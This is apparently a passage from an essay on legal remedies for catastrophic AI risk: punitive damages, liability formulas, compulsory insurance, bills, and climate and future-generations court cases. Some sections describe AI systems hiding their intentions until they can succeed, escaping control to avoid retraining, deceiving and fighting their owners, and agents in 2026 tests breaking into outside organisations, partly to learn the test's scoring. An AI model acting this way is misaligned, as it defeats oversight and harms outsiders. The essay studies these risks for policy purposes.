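The most serious practical objection is that a catastrophe might happen without any smaller incident first that could lead to a lawsuit. A system capable of killing everyone may also be clever enough to behave well until it can succeed, in which case its developer would never expect to pay damages. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, accepts that his plan would not work for such risks.

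He still gives reasons to expect near misses. Some systems will care only about finishing their current task, so being caught afterwards won't deter them. Others may try to escape human control too early, perhaps because they expect retraining to change their goals. A near miss doesn't have to happen, as long as the developer thinks one is likely enough to guard against.

A developer might also prevent near misses without reducing the risk of catastrophe. Suppose N is $2 billion, a near miss is 50 per cent likely, and a cheap filter cuts that to 5 per cent but makes catastrophe no less likely. If courts always award $2 billion, the filter lowers the developer's expected punitive damages from $1 billion to $100 million. If courts divide N by the chance of a near miss, the award rises from $4 billion to $40 billion and the expected cost stays at $2 billion, so the filter saves no punitive damages.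 The stricter version of the formula therefore removes this incentive, but only while the developer can afford the award and some chance of a near miss remains.

Ramakrishnan warns that liability also discourages companies from investigating and disclosing new risks, because whatever they find may help a future plaintiff. Weil's standard reduces the advantage of ignorance by covering what a developer should have known as well as what it did know. Some advantage remains, because an outsider will struggle to show what an experiment nobody ran would have revealed.

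Weil proposes compulsory insurance to restrain developers who dismiss the danger. The most capable systems would need the most cover, and a developer could not release its system unless an insurer agreed to cover it or investors put up the money instead. Weil was still presenting this plan in February 2026, according to Harvard College's events calendar. An insurer would be more cautious than an optimistic founder, but it too would pay nothing after extinction, so it would be cautious only about claims it might still be around to pay. The plan would also require several states, including California and New York, to lift their bans on companies insuring against punitive damages.

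### Hanson's checklist

The economist Robin Hanson had already proposed charging for near misses. "Foom" is slang for an AI system that improves itself so fast that nobody can stop it. Hanson argues in *Foom Liability* that this scenario needs so many specific things to go wrong that, for each full disaster, many more should fall just short. He would set damages at

D = (M + H) × Fᴺ

where H is the victims' harm, and M and F are numbers that lawmakers choose, with M above 0 and F above 1. N here is a count of how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm: self-improvement, acting as an agent, a wide range of tasks, deliberate deception, negligent monitoring by the owner, greatly changed values, fighting the owner for control, and stealing other people's property.

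Weil's clinical trial might show three of these signs: agency, deception and poor monitoring. If M is $1 million and F is 2, the developer would owe $11 million × 2³, or $88 million. With all eight signs, it would owe about $2.8 billion.

Under Hanson's formula, the jury doesn't have to estimate a probability of extinction. Weil replies that several of the signs are matters of degree and that nothing justifies giving them equal weight. The formula also doesn't set a value on the future. Lawmakers would need to set F at about 3.0 to charge $81 billion when all eight signs are present, and at about 3.5 to include the unborn at 1 per cent. Someone listening to a debate over those two numbers couldn't tell that it was about whether to count the unborn.

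Hanson would also require insurance and strict liability. A reply on the forum LessWrong, also titled *foom liability*, suggests making the most ambitious laboratories insure against $10 billion to $100 billion in damage. Its author first took Hanson's plan for a near-total ban on advanced AI, but came to see it as a modest improvement on such a ban.

### Would the 2026 break-ins count?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber-security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in July.

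These incidents fit Weil's idea well because the agents went beyond what their developers intended and harmed outsiders, and stronger isolation and monitoring would presumably reduce both such harm and the risk of a far worse escape. METR thought the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the test's scoring worked. The system in the clinical trial also had a narrow aim. The jury would still have to decide whether the developer could have been confident beforehand that its agents would not pursue broader aims.

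Current law fits them less well. The developers had not sold the agents to anyone for these tests, so product liability would probably not apply. Ramakrishnan notes that negligence law compensates purely financial losses only in narrow circumstances. If a test was badly configured, a plaintiff could at least point to a specific mistake. Recklessness would be harder to show for a first incident than for a repeat.

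Even a plaintiff who won might recover little. If a victim proved $5 million in losses, a nine-to-one limit would allow $45 million in punitive damages. That equals the expected loss to living people from an extinction risk of about 1 in 1.8 billion. Under Hanson's formula, a victim with no provable loss could still recover something, because M is always above zero.

The break-ins are evidence against the view that dangerous systems will give no warning, but they are weaker evidence about systems that can hide their intentions, because nobody would have caught those.

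### A state insurer

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that punitive damages would improve safety much. Injuries linked to catastrophe may be hard to find, juries' estimates would vary widely, and a company might gain more by spending on good lawyers than on safety research. He proposes instead a compulsory government programme that would charge developers a fee for each large training run and cover their liability in return.

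The fee would depend on a regular survey of experts, including the developers. Nobody can check their forecasts of extinction against events, so the survey would use a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted. If respondents expect 10 per cent of their colleagues to answer "1 in 1,000" and 30 per cent do, that answer earns a bonus. In theory each respondent does best by answering honestly, provided most others do too. Developers would still want to understate the risk, so the programme could leave out a company's own answers when setting that company's fee.

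Trout criticises the US nuclear programme for basing its fees on a reactor's maximum power, which rewarded operators for building smaller plants but not for running them safely. Yet he recommends basing the AI fee on computing power, adjusted for the efficiency of the software. That fee would have much the same fault unless it also reflected each company's precautions.

Weil rejects the nuclear model for another reason. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what operators must pay and leaves larger losses to the public. He takes no position on whether that suits reactors, which engineers know how to make safe. But he thinks this arrangement makes sense only if liability is mainly meant to compensate victims. He wants AI developers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes so that they look for ways to reduce it.

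Trout admits in a footnote that governments could not pay after an existential catastrophe either. For extinction, his insurance works as a tax on risk, which is how he describes it. The tax improves on a lawsuit because the government collects it before training begins, which stops developers who cannot pay, and because it requires neither a near miss nor a plaintiff. The agency that estimates the cost of each disaster could count losses to the unborn without deciding whether they have a right to sue.

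### Bills and laws since 2025

Legislators have so far concentrated on harm to identifiable people, especially users of chatbots. Ramakrishnan lists several measures:

| Measure | What it does or would do |
|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (US Senate bill, 2025) | Let people sue AI developers under federal rules modelled on product liability |
| California AB 316 (law) | Stops defendants from arguing that the AI acted on its own |
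| California SB 243 (law) | Lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots |
| Michigan SB 760 (bill) | Let minors harmed by companion chatbots sue, including for punitive damages |
| Florida SB 482 (bill, 2026) | Let minors and guardians claim up to $10,000 per violation from companion-chatbot operators |
| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act (laws) | Require leading developers to publish safety plans and report incidents |

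None of these would make a developer pay for a catastrophe that did not happen. AB 316 would still help the victim of a break-in, because the developer could not blame its agents. The safety plans and incident reports required in California and New York could help a jury decide what a developer should have known.

Weil told AXRP that when legislatures change tort law, they almost always make it harder to sue. He has also found state legislators reluctant to offend technology companies. He hopes that a future alarm will make bans on advanced AI politically possible, and that requiring developers to pay for the risks they take will then look like the moderate choice.

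## Court rulings on future generations and their use against AI risk

People sometimes use constitutions and human-rights treaties, which bind governments, to make a government prevent harm before anyone can sue for damages. Since 1993, courts in several countries have ruled for claimants who complained partly about harm to future generations. Almost all of these cases concern forests or the climate.

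| Case | Who sued | What the court did |
|---|---|---|
| *Oposa v. Factoran*, Philippines, 1993 | Children, through their parents | Let a suit to cancel logging licences go ahead |
| Supreme Court of Colombia, 2018 | 25 children and young adults | Ordered a plan to stop deforestation in the Amazon |
| *Neubauer*, Germany, 2021 | Mostly young people, some from Bangladesh and Nepal | Told parliament to set out emission cuts after 2030 |
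| *KlimaSeniorinnen*, European Court of Human Rights, 2024 | Four older Swiss women and an association | Found Switzerland in breach and let it choose the remedy |
| Constitutional Court of South Korea, 2024 | More than 250 people, many of them children | Told parliament to set targets for 2031 to 2049 |
| *Held v. Montana*, state Supreme Court, 2024 | 16 children and young people | Struck down a ban on considering greenhouse gases in environmental reviews |
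| *Juliana v. United States*, 2015 to 2025 | 21 children and young people | Dismissed the case |

### Rights for generations not yet born

According to the Asian Development Bank, the Philippine children argued that logging would strip the country of its forests within ten years. The government replied that the question was political. The Supreme Court disagreed, and the judges found "no difficulty" in letting the children sue for themselves, their generation and those to come, in a passage reproduced in University College Cork's *Case Law Database*.

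Including the unborn added little to the case, because the children already had the same constitutional right to "a balanced and healthful ecology". ESCR-Net's *Oposa et al. v. Fulgencio S. Factoran, Jr. et al* quotes the court's reasoning that the children, by asserting their own right, also performed a duty to protect that right for later generations. The court could have made any order for the children that it could have made for the unborn. The case went back to a lower court, the plaintiffs did not pursue it to a final judgment, and the legal scholar Dante Gatmaytan called it a Pyrrhic victory.

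Colombia's Supreme Court went further in 2018, holding that people not yet born have environmental rights that limit what the living may do. It also recognised the Amazon as a holder of rights. The court gave the government four months to produce a plan against deforestation and five to draw up an "intergenerational pact" with the plaintiffs and others. A year later, the plaintiffs' lawyers told the courts that the government had not complied.

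In an advisory opinion published in July 2025, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights recognised a right to a healthy climate that protects present and future generations collectively. A narrow majority also declared that no state may ever permit conduct that irreversibly damages the ecosystems on which life depends. This comes close to a ban on endangering humanity, but because it protects the balance of nature, an AI system that killed every human and left ecosystems intact might not breach it.

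### Rights for people already alive

Other courts have helped later generations only by protecting people already alive. Germany's 2019 climate law allowed enough emissions before 2030 to use up most of the country's carbon budget, the amount it can still emit while doing its share to limit warming. Official advisers put that budget at 6.7 billion tonnes from 2020, of which less than 1 billion would have remained after 2030. The young people who sued would then have faced drastic limits on anything that causes emissions, such as travel and heating. The German Federal Constitutional Court (2021) held that the law already threatened their own future freedom, because the emissions could not be undone.

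The judges said that future generations do not yet have fundamental rights. The constitution obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life for them, but they cannot claim this protection as a right. Parliament tightened the law within months. A later government loosened parts of it, and International IDEA's *Neubauer et al. v Germany (Federal Constitutional Court, 2021)* reports that Greenpeace, Germanwatch and 55,000 citizens have sued again.

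South Korea's law had a similar gap after 2030, and the Constitutional Court gave parliament until February 2026 to fill it. One claimant was a 20-week-old fetus when his lawyers filed the case in 2022, and a toddler when the court ruled. None of the other cases had a claimant this young at filing, but he too had already been conceived.

Montana's constitution promises a healthy environment "for present and future generations", but the plaintiffs in *Held* relied on harm to themselves, including breathing problems from wildfire smoke. After they won, the legislature passed laws in 2025 that limit what environmental reviews must cover and how agencies may use them.

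Four older women who feared dying in heatwaves, and an association, sued Switzerland over climate change in the European Court of Human Rights (*Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland*, 2024). The judges rejected the women's individual claims because none of them had suffered enough to count as a victim. They let the association sue, partly because later generations will bear more of the harm and have no say in today's decisions. But they held that a state's duties under the European Convention on Human Rights extend only to people now alive. The Council of Europe's member governments, which supervise Switzerland's response, found its measures insufficient and asked for another report in 2026, according to International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)*.

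In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that states must take proper care to prevent serious harm to the climate, including by regulating private companies. It said the interests of future generations should guide how states apply existing law, but it did not give those generations rights of their own.

### Why *Juliana* failed

The plaintiffs in *Juliana* included "future generations", with the climate scientist James Hansen as their guardian. In 2020 two of three judges on a federal appeals court threw the case out. They accepted that climate change was harming some of the young plaintiffs and that government policy had contributed. But they refused to order a plan to phase out fossil fuels, because a court would have to supervise it for decades and make choices that belong to elected politicians. The plaintiffs tried to revive the case with narrower demands, but the Supreme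 Court refused to hear it in March 2025.

Judge Josephine Staton dissented. She argued that the US Constitution does not allow the government to bring about the nation's destruction, because every other right depends on the nation's survival. She compared the government's conduct to shutting down its only defences as an asteroid approaches.

### Does a right to decent conditions include a right to exist?

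All the climate rulings assume that people will exist in the future. A right to clean air in 2100, for example, protects whoever is alive then. If AI kills everyone before 2100, nobody will be breathing dirty air, so nobody's right to clean air will have been violated.

A six-year-old with a right to a liveable climate at 70 must also have a right not to be killed before then. This reasoning applies to anyone already alive, but it does not extend to people who are never conceived, since on a strict person-affecting view they lose nothing.

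A duty that is not owed to any particular person avoids this problem. It would be odd for the German constitution to require the state to preserve the foundations of life for later generations but let it prevent those generations from existing. A court could reasonably conclude that the duty covers humanity's survival, but the German judges did not need to decide this. The Ecologic Institute notes that the judges also left open whether citizens have a right to a minimum ecological standard of living or to a "humane future". Staton's argument could lead to a similar duty, although it concerns the survival of one country.

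People alive today can sue on the basis of their own right to life alone, since a 1 per cent chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths. Leaving out the unborn matters more when a government defends its policy by citing the benefits of AI. A court that weighed only the interests of the living might then accept a much higher risk than someone concerned with humanity's survival would, as in Bostrom's example.

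### Earlier lawsuits over the end of the world

Judges have already ruled on extinction risk from a technology. Opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, claimed that it might create black holes that would swallow the Earth. The European Court of Human Rights refused to stop its launch in 2008, according to Swissinfo's *Court rejects protest against Big Bang machine*.

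An opponent of the Large Hadron Collider asked Germany's Constitutional Court to make the government intervene. She argued that Germany, as a member of the organisation running the accelerator, had to ensure that it used only a harmless amount of energy, according to BreakingNews.ie's *Large Hadron Collider unlikely to cause apocalypse, court rules*. The court dismissed her complaint in 2010. It said she could not give a "coherent account" of how the disaster would happen and that overwhelming scientific opinion saw no danger, *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010) reports. The judges also held that a claimant must explain how a feared disaster could happen, however large it would be, because otherwise anyone could stop any research by imagining a large enough catastrophe.

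A claimant worried about AI could meet that test more easily, because researchers have described in some detail how people might lose control of it, and many of those building it share the concern. Several other parts of the case would still be difficult.

### Who has sued over AI

No one appears to have brought a constitutional or human-rights case against a government for failing to protect people from extinction by AI. *We Are Running Out of Time to Stop Artificial Intelligence*, a self-published appeal, claims that its author petitioned the US Supreme Court for urgent regulation, but the court cannot write new laws on request.

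People have sued companies instead. Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer in Hawaii, asked a federal court to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company adopted certain safety measures. He wrote in Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* that OpenAI had itself called for these measures. The US District Court for the District of Hawaii ruled against him in *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), mainly because he could not show an imminent injury to himself. The judge quoted a judge in California who had told the plaintiffs in another AI case that they were in a court of law, "not a town hall meeting".

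In November 2026, four nonprofit groups asked a California state court to stop five leading AI companies from developing new models. The groups rely on state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, and they cite the companies' own warnings about human extinction. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that the groups also claim they were injured themselves, because they had to divert money and staff from other work to deal with harm from AI.

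Some governments are suing too. Florida has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Eight other states want to stop the company from building self-improving AI unless it can ensure the system follows human values. Their complaints centre on harm to ChatGPT's users, especially teenagers.

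### A lawsuit against a government

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, by Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), sets out much of the legal argument that a group of students would need if they sued their government for failing to regulate the most advanced AI systems. It bases the government's duty on the right to life of existing people, so the students would not have to prove that the unborn have rights.

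The students must first show that they have standing to sue. The plaintiffs in *Held* could point to smoke they had already breathed, but extinction causes no early injuries to measure. It also threatens everybody equally, and US federal courts usually reject complaints that the whole public shares. Hunt's expertise in AI safety did not help him because it gave him no greater personal stake than his neighbours had.

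Germany would be a better place to sue. In *Neubauer* the judges held that a person's rights can be at risk even if millions of others face the same danger. At the European Court of Human Rights, an association might sue on behalf of its members, but the court created that route specifically for climate change and still forbids lawsuits brought purely in the public interest.

**The government's duty.** In the climate cases, governments had already set targets by law or treaty, so judges could check whether official plans were adequate and consistent. No treaty sets an acceptable level of extinction risk from AI. Druzin and colleagues point out that the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI does not specifically address this risk.

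Druzin and colleagues rely instead on older cases about dangerous activities. The European Court of Human Rights has held that states must regulate activities that could kill people nearby, such as running a waste site or reservoir, whoever carries them out. Druzin and colleagues combine this duty with the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not justify delay when the harm could be irreversible. They argue that together these rules oblige states to regulate AI.

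Some of the legal decisions that are cited in support of action on AI risk provide weaker support than suggested. A complaint by Torres Strait Islanders to the UN Human Rights Committee about rising seas has been cited as evidence that a threat need not be imminent. The committee considered harm 10 to 15 years away, but it rejected the claim under the right to life because Australia still had time to act. A government could likewise argue that it still has time to act on AI. The International Court of Justice has also said that precaution does not automatically shift the burden of proof, so developers would not necessarily have to prove their systems safe.

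The students would have even less to rely on in the United States. Its Constitution generally does not require the government to protect people from private parties, and the federal judge in an American lawsuit over the collider refused to hear arguments based on Europe's precautionary principle, as Tan recounts.

National security could be another obstacle. In 1996 the International Court of Justice acknowledged that nuclear weapons could destroy civilisation and harm future generations. But its judges split evenly, and the court ruled, on its president's casting vote, that it could not decide whether using such weapons would be unlawful if a state's survival were at stake. A government that regards advanced AI as vital to its defence could make a similar argument.

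Judges in climate cases could rely on evidence from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose summaries governments approve line by line. No scientific body on AI has comparable standing. The International AI Safety Report, which more than 30 governments support, describes wide disagreement about whether people could lose control of AI. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in 2025, but the panel is too new to have the IPCC's authority.

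The students could cite the AI Impacts survey of researchers, and the government could reply that the answers varied widely and that the question covered more than extinction. The survey might be enough to show a serious possibility, but the European court sometimes requires a "real and immediate" risk to life.

Uncertainty is less of a problem for a government that wants to regulate. Druzin and colleagues cite trade rulings that allow a country to base health rules on the views of a respected minority of scientists. The students could use these rulings to show that regulation would be lawful, but not that the law requires it.

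**Causation.** Every tonne of carbon dioxide adds to warming, so each country's emissions matter even if other countries emit more. A limit on AI, however, may achieve nothing if developers elsewhere build the same system. Hunt lost partly because the judge saw no sign that banning OpenAI from Hawaii would help while its competitors could stay.

Suppose AI creates a 1 per cent risk of extinction and one country's laboratories account for a tenth of it. Regulation that removed that tenth would prevent an expected 8 million deaths worldwide if nobody else took over the work, but none if a foreign rival did so with equal care.

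The most useful defendant would be a country that hosts leading AI laboratories. Most of these laboratories are in the United States or China, and neither country has accepted the jurisdiction of a regional human-rights court. The European Court of Human Rights is unlikely to help with laboratories outside its member states' control. In 2024 it rejected a case that six young Portuguese people had brought against 33 countries, largely because most of those countries had no jurisdiction over the claimants.

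The German court could tell parliament to set emission targets for the years after 2030 without choosing the targets itself. It could do this because a carbon budget let judges see that the existing plan left too many of the cuts for later. Courts have no comparable budget for AI, because nobody can calculate how much more capable it can become before it is dangerous.

A court could still order the government to assess the danger, publish its findings and explain how it will respond. The dangerous-activities cases also support rules on licensing and supervision, but Druzin and colleagues do not say what form those rules should take for AI. The students would be more likely to win an order for a plan than a ban on new models.

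A court ruling on AI risk might come too late. *Neubauer* took more than two years from the first complaint to the ruling, and *Juliana* lasted almost ten. A government can make up for slow progress on emissions with deeper cuts later, but it could not make up for a delay that let AI cause human extinction.

### Offices that speak for later generations

Constitutions could give future lawsuits a firmer basis. Legal researchers Renan Araújo and Leonie Koessler found that 81 of the world's 196 constitutions mentioned future generations in 2021. But many of these clauses concern only the environment or natural resources, and a mention in a preamble may not give anyone a right to sue.

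Wales has gone further than most countries by requiring public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions, under its Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015. A commissioner reviews their work, and they must follow the commissioner's recommendations unless they have a good reason not to, but the commissioner cannot veto a decision. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a new motorway near Newport, which the Welsh government cancelled in 2019. The government cited cost and environmental damage, so her influence is hard to measure.

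The Act has been less useful in court. When parents cited it to fight a school closure, a High Court judge said it set only a general target and refused to let the challenge proceed. The Act also applies to public bodies, not private companies, so the commissioner could question how a Welsh hospital uses AI but could not stop a private laboratory from training a dangerous system.

In 2007 Hungary created a parliamentary commissioner for future generations, who could investigate complaints, join court cases and demand an end to activities that damaged the environment. A reform that took effect in 2012 made the commissioner a deputy to the general human-rights commissioner and weakened the office's powers. Israel's commissioner for future generations, appointed in 2001, could ask parliament for time to examine a bill. Parliament did not replace him when his term ended in 2006, and later abolished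 the post. Both cases show that politicians can easily weaken or remove a representative of people who cannot vote.

At a 2024 summit, UN member states adopted a Declaration on Future Generations, which defines future generations as those that do not yet exist and will inherit the planet. This definition assumes that they will exist. Member states promised to take their interests into account, but the declaration creates no enforceable rights. At the same summit, member states adopted a separate agreement on digital technology, which led to the UN's scientific panel on AI.

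### Should judges decide?

Swiss voters rejected a stricter climate law in a 2021 referendum, and three years later the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the country was doing too little about climate change. Both chambers of the Swiss parliament protested that the court had gone too far. Critics of such rulings argue that judges have no mandate to decide how much people alive today should give up for later generations, and no special knowledge of what those generations will want.

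The usual reply is that courts exist partly to protect people whom majorities ignore, and people who cannot vote are especially easy to ignore. This argument is strong when a government leaves burdens to people who have no say. But judges and those who appoint them also belong to the present generation, and judges may be no better at estimating the danger from AI than the officials they overrule.

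The objection is stronger for AI than for most climate cases. Delaying AI could deprive living people of cures, so a court that ordered a long pause would be weighing some lives against others on very uncertain evidence. Requiring the government to investigate the risk and justify its response would interfere much less with voters' choices. Parliament could still decide to accept the danger, but it would have to do so openly and with an official estimate of the risk.
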